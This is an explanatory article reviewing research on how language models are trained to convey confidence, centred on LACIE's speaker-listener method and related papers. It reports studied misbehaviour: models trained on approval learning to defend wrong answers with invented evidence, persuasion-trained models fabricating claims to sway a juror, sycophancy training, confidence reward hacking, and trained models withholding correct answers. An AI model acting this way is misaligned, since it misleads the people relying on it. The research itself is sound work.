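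## Training a language model with a listener in mind

Developers can teach a model how certain to sound by including an audience in its training. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) did this in *LACIE* with two language models, a speaker that answers questions and a listener that accepts or rejects the answers.

The researchers took 10,000 trivia questions and had the speaker, Mistral 7B, answer each one ten times. They prompted it to show how confident it was and why. The listener was also Mistral 7B, with instructions to pretend it knew nothing about the world and to judge an answer only by how sure it sounded. The researchers removed the answer from the text because the listener otherwise tended to accept answers it would have given. With the answer removed, the listener also had no opinion for the speaker to agree with, so the speaker couldn't win it over through a strategic attitude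 shift.

### Four outcomes and a preference pair

Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day. The right answer is Jupiter. The table shows four invented answers and the listener's reactions. The listener accepts an answer if its probability of accepting is above 66%, the median in the training data.

| Answer | Probability of accepting | Outcome | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jupiter. It spins once in under ten hours." | 90% | Right, accepted | +1 |
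| "Maybe Jupiter? I'm mostly guessing." | 20% | Right, rejected | −0.5 |
| "Definitely Mercury, as it's closest to the Sun." | 85% | Wrong, accepted | −1 |
| "Possibly Mercury, but I'm not at all sure." | 30% | Wrong, rejected | +1 |

The points come from a later test with human readers. Training used only the order of the outcomes, which is the same in both. Each training example pairs two answers to one question, and training makes the speaker more likely to write the better answer relative to the worse one. Pairing the two Mercury answers teaches it to hedge when it is wrong, and pairing the two Jupiter answers teaches it to sound sure when it is right.

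Under this scoring, if an answer has probability *p* of being right, sounding sure earns 2*p* − 1 points on average and hedging earns 1 − 1.5*p*. Sounding sure is better when *p* is above about 57%, so the speaker has no reason to sound less sure of an answer that is 60% likely to be right than of one that is 99% likely.

One of the five kinds of pair ranks a hesitant wrong answer (Mercury) above a hesitant right answer (Jupiter), because a listener should reject a wrong answer and accept a right one. This kind makes up a fifth of the 13,785 pairs.

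### More doubt in the right places

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the trained speakers on 1,000 new trivia questions. They used the listener's probability of accepting an answer as the measure of how much confidence the answer conveyed. The table shows the results for models that had not been instruction-tuned beforehand.

| Model | Discrimination, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | No answer given, before and after |
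|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.15, 0.12 | 1%, 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.19, 0.12 | 13%, 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53, 0.80 | 0.27, 0.14 | 13%, 33% |

Before training, the models sounded about equally sure whether they were right or wrong. Training with a listener improved discrimination the most, although the paper calls this calibration. Training the same models to prefer right answers, without a listener, raised discrimination only to between 0.58 and 0.65.

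The models also began to say "I don't know" far more often, even though none of the training examples included that response. Before training, Mistral was right on 59% of the questions it answered, and afterwards on 60%, so training seems to have changed mainly what it reported rather than its knowledge. There is also no sign that the odd pairs taught it to give wrong answers.

Mistral's new caution also led it to withhold correct answers. The original model had been right on 33% of the questions that the trained version declined. For Llama 3 70B, the figure was 47%. For example, the original Mistral correctly named "Upside Down" as a number one single from a Diana Ross album, while the trained version said it wasn't familiar with her work. The two Llama models that were already instruction-tuned mostly kept answering. The larger one declined 5% of questions after training, up from 2%, but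 its discrimination improved less, from 0.61 to 0.70. The instruction-tuned Mistral declined 29%, up from 14%.

When the trained Mistral's confidence was high, its answers were more detailed and sometimes sounded rude. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh."

### What five readers accepted

To test whether people reacted as the listener did, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues showed five online workers answers from the original and trained versions of Mistral. They presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a trivia game and left out questions the workers could answer themselves.

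| Outcome | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |

Workers accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the original, and almost as many right ones. Under the point system, they would have scored 6 with the original model and 33.5 with the trained one. Rejecting every answer would have scored 23.5 with the original model and 22.5 with the trained one, so the original model's wording left these readers worse off than if they had rejected everything.

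It is less clear how much the workers learned from careful wording. The counts of wrong answers apparently include cases where the trained model said it didn't know. If it did this about a quarter of the time, as in the larger test, that alone could explain most of the drop. Declining to answer still protects a reader from a confident mistake, but rejecting "I don't know" takes no skill. The workers also knew that accepting a wrong answer lost them more points than rejecting a right one, which may have made them more responsive to doubt than ordinary users are.

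### Rewarding acceptance alone

If training had favored accepted answers regardless of correctness, it would have chosen the confident Mercury answer over the hesitant Jupiter one. Companies commonly train models on human approval, which carries a similar risk. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), human raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct.

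Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small Llama model to write answers that a simulated rater would prefer. They based the rater on the choices of ordinary chatbot users. People then had three minutes to check each answer against a long passage. Training raised the approval rate by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people approved 47% of the original answers and 70% of the ones written after training. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

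When the rater was based on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question, the checkers' error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two options they had.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, removed correctness from the reward. They had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and rewarded them almost entirely for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. With a juror who started at 10%, the average shift in the smaller model's trials grew from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not favour them over fabrications.

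The researchers also checked whether the models recognised their own fabrications. They extracted fabricated claims and asked versions of the model from different stages of training whether the claims were true. Later versions were worse at spotting the same fabrications, and the models did worse when they answered during the trial than outside it. This suggests that rewarding persuasion affected the models' judgment as well as what they told the juror, though the training may simply have made them worse at reading evidence.

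Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. Combining instructions about acceptable arguments with good examples and penalties for bad ones worked best. The penalties serve roughly the same purpose as the worst outcome in LACIE, discouraging a model from winning the listener over in the wrong way.

### Training a model to agree

A model can also be trained for a listener who wants agreement. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting it. Words that expressed certainty could earn up to another 0.5. This experiment trained the model to be sycophantic, whereas earlier ones only showed the user's view to a model that had already been trained.

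Sahoo then measured token probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model (*p* = 0.38) and 0.099 for a version trained on correct trivia answers. Sahoo acknowledges that the effect was not significant and uses "collapse" to describe where the trend might lead, but one small difference is little evidence of a trend.

Rescaling the probabilities on a separate set of questions weakens the case further. With both models rescaled, the sycophantic model's error was 0.042, lower than the original model's 0.060. Sahoo still sees a sign of lasting damage, because the model trained on correct answers had a slightly lower error of 0.037 after rescaling.

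These results don't rule out harm from such training. The 95% interval for the sycophantic model's error runs from 0.082 to 0.135, so the experiment could have missed a considerably larger rise. The training may also have been too weak. Before it began, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo's main evidence that its behaviour changed is a rise in the training loss rather than a count of how often it agreed afterwards. The test questions apparently contained no planted answers, so the test would have missed a model that had learned to flatter only users who stated an opinion. Token probabilities also can't show whether the model's wording became more certain, which the reward directly encouraged.

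### Listeners who give a probability

LACIE's listener only accepts or rejects an answer. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), a slightly earlier paper, uses a listener that assigns probabilities. Its model, Llama 2 7B, writes a paragraph on a topic, and a simulated reader uses the paragraph to judge how likely each possible answer to a related question is. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer.

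Suppose a yes-or-no claim is right 60% of the time. If the paragraph leaves the reader 60% sure of it, the average reward is

0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67.

If it leaves the reader 95% sure, the average reward falls to −1.23. LACIE's listener would probably accept the claim in both cases, so LACIE would treat them alike. Band and colleagues report that, in tests with simulated and human readers, their model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

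The researchers first taught Llama to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic, had another model summarise them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama on the summaries. For example, if nine paragraphs in ten name the same band, the summary should name it with about 90% confidence.

Another approach is to train the listener. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist bad arguments also stopped accepting good ones, while models trained only to accept good arguments became easier to mislead. Training models to do both worked best, for the same reason LACIE needs both pairs that reward confidence and pairs that reward doubt.

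Much of the later work on stated confidence leaves the listener out. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), for instance, compares a model's stated confidence directly with whether its answer was right. This is simpler, but it can reward deliberately wrong answers, a problem that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If the only penalty is the Brier score, a model loses 0.24 points on average when it honestly states 60% confidence in an answer, but nothing when it gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

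Adding 1 point for a right answer fixes this. The average reward for an honest answer becomes

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²,

which is 0.36 at 60% and 0 for the deliberate mistake, so the model gains by giving its best answer. Tan and colleagues found that models do exploit badly designed rewards on ordinary datasets. LACIE's order of outcomes has the same weakness on paper, since a wrong answer that the listener rejects counts as much as a right one it accepts.

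A language model trained with a reward that doesn't involve a listener learns to state its confidence as an accurate number, but not which words will give a reader the same impression, because that depends on the reader.

### Readers who hear different degrees of certainty

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had bilingual people answer difficult geography questions in English and in French, German or Japanese. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. The researchers combined these choices with GPT-4o's error rate when it used strong wording on a separate set of exam questions.

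| Language | Reliance on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak. But participants relied on weak, moderate and strong wording more in Japanese than in English. Hedges are common in Japanese, so readers may treat them as politeness. A model that hedged in Japanese as it does in English, or simply hedged more, could easily misjudge how much its readers would trust it.

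The last column covers only strongly worded answers, which were less common in Japanese, so it doesn't show that Japanese readers would accept more wrong answers overall. The expressions also came from GPT-4o's output in each language and were not exact translations.

Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages how likely an AI seemed to consider its answer correct. Japanese readers gave strong expressions of certainty lower probabilities than the others did. A reader can think that an answer sounds only 75% sure and still rely on it, perhaps because looking it up is too much trouble. So it matters for training whether a simulated listener copies people's ratings or their choices.

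The same study found that Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest expressions higher probabilities than speakers of the other languages did. Speakers of the same language also disagreed with each other, sometimes giving ranges for the same expression that did not overlap. The true disagreement may be larger, because the researchers excluded people who read strong expressions as very doubtful or weak ones as fairly certain. Even one reader may be inconsistent. Ulmer and colleagues review research which found that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

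*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank probability words much as people do but take them to mean higher probabilities. If a model acting as the simulated listener takes "likely" to mean 80% and people take it to mean 70%, a speaker trained on that listener will say "likely" when it is 80% sure, and people will think it is only 70% sure.

Correcting the average wouldn't make one style work for every reader. If a model says "probably" for claims that are right 60% of the time, a reader who takes the word to mean 60% has an average Brier score of 0.24, and one who takes it to mean 80% has 0.28. A weaker word might bring the second reader down to 60% but the first down to 40%, which would swap their scores.

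Stating a number would avoid some misunderstandings of a model's confidence, and so would training with a different listener for each language. Terranova and colleagues built a tool that could help by predicting native speakers' average interpretation of an expression to within about 7.5 percentage points. A model that adapted its wording to individual readers could look sycophantic to anyone who compared its answers. To check whether it was, researchers could ask each reader afterwards how likely the claim is. If the model has changed only its wording and not the confidence it conveys, a reader who hopes the claim is true and one who hopes it is false should give about the same figure.
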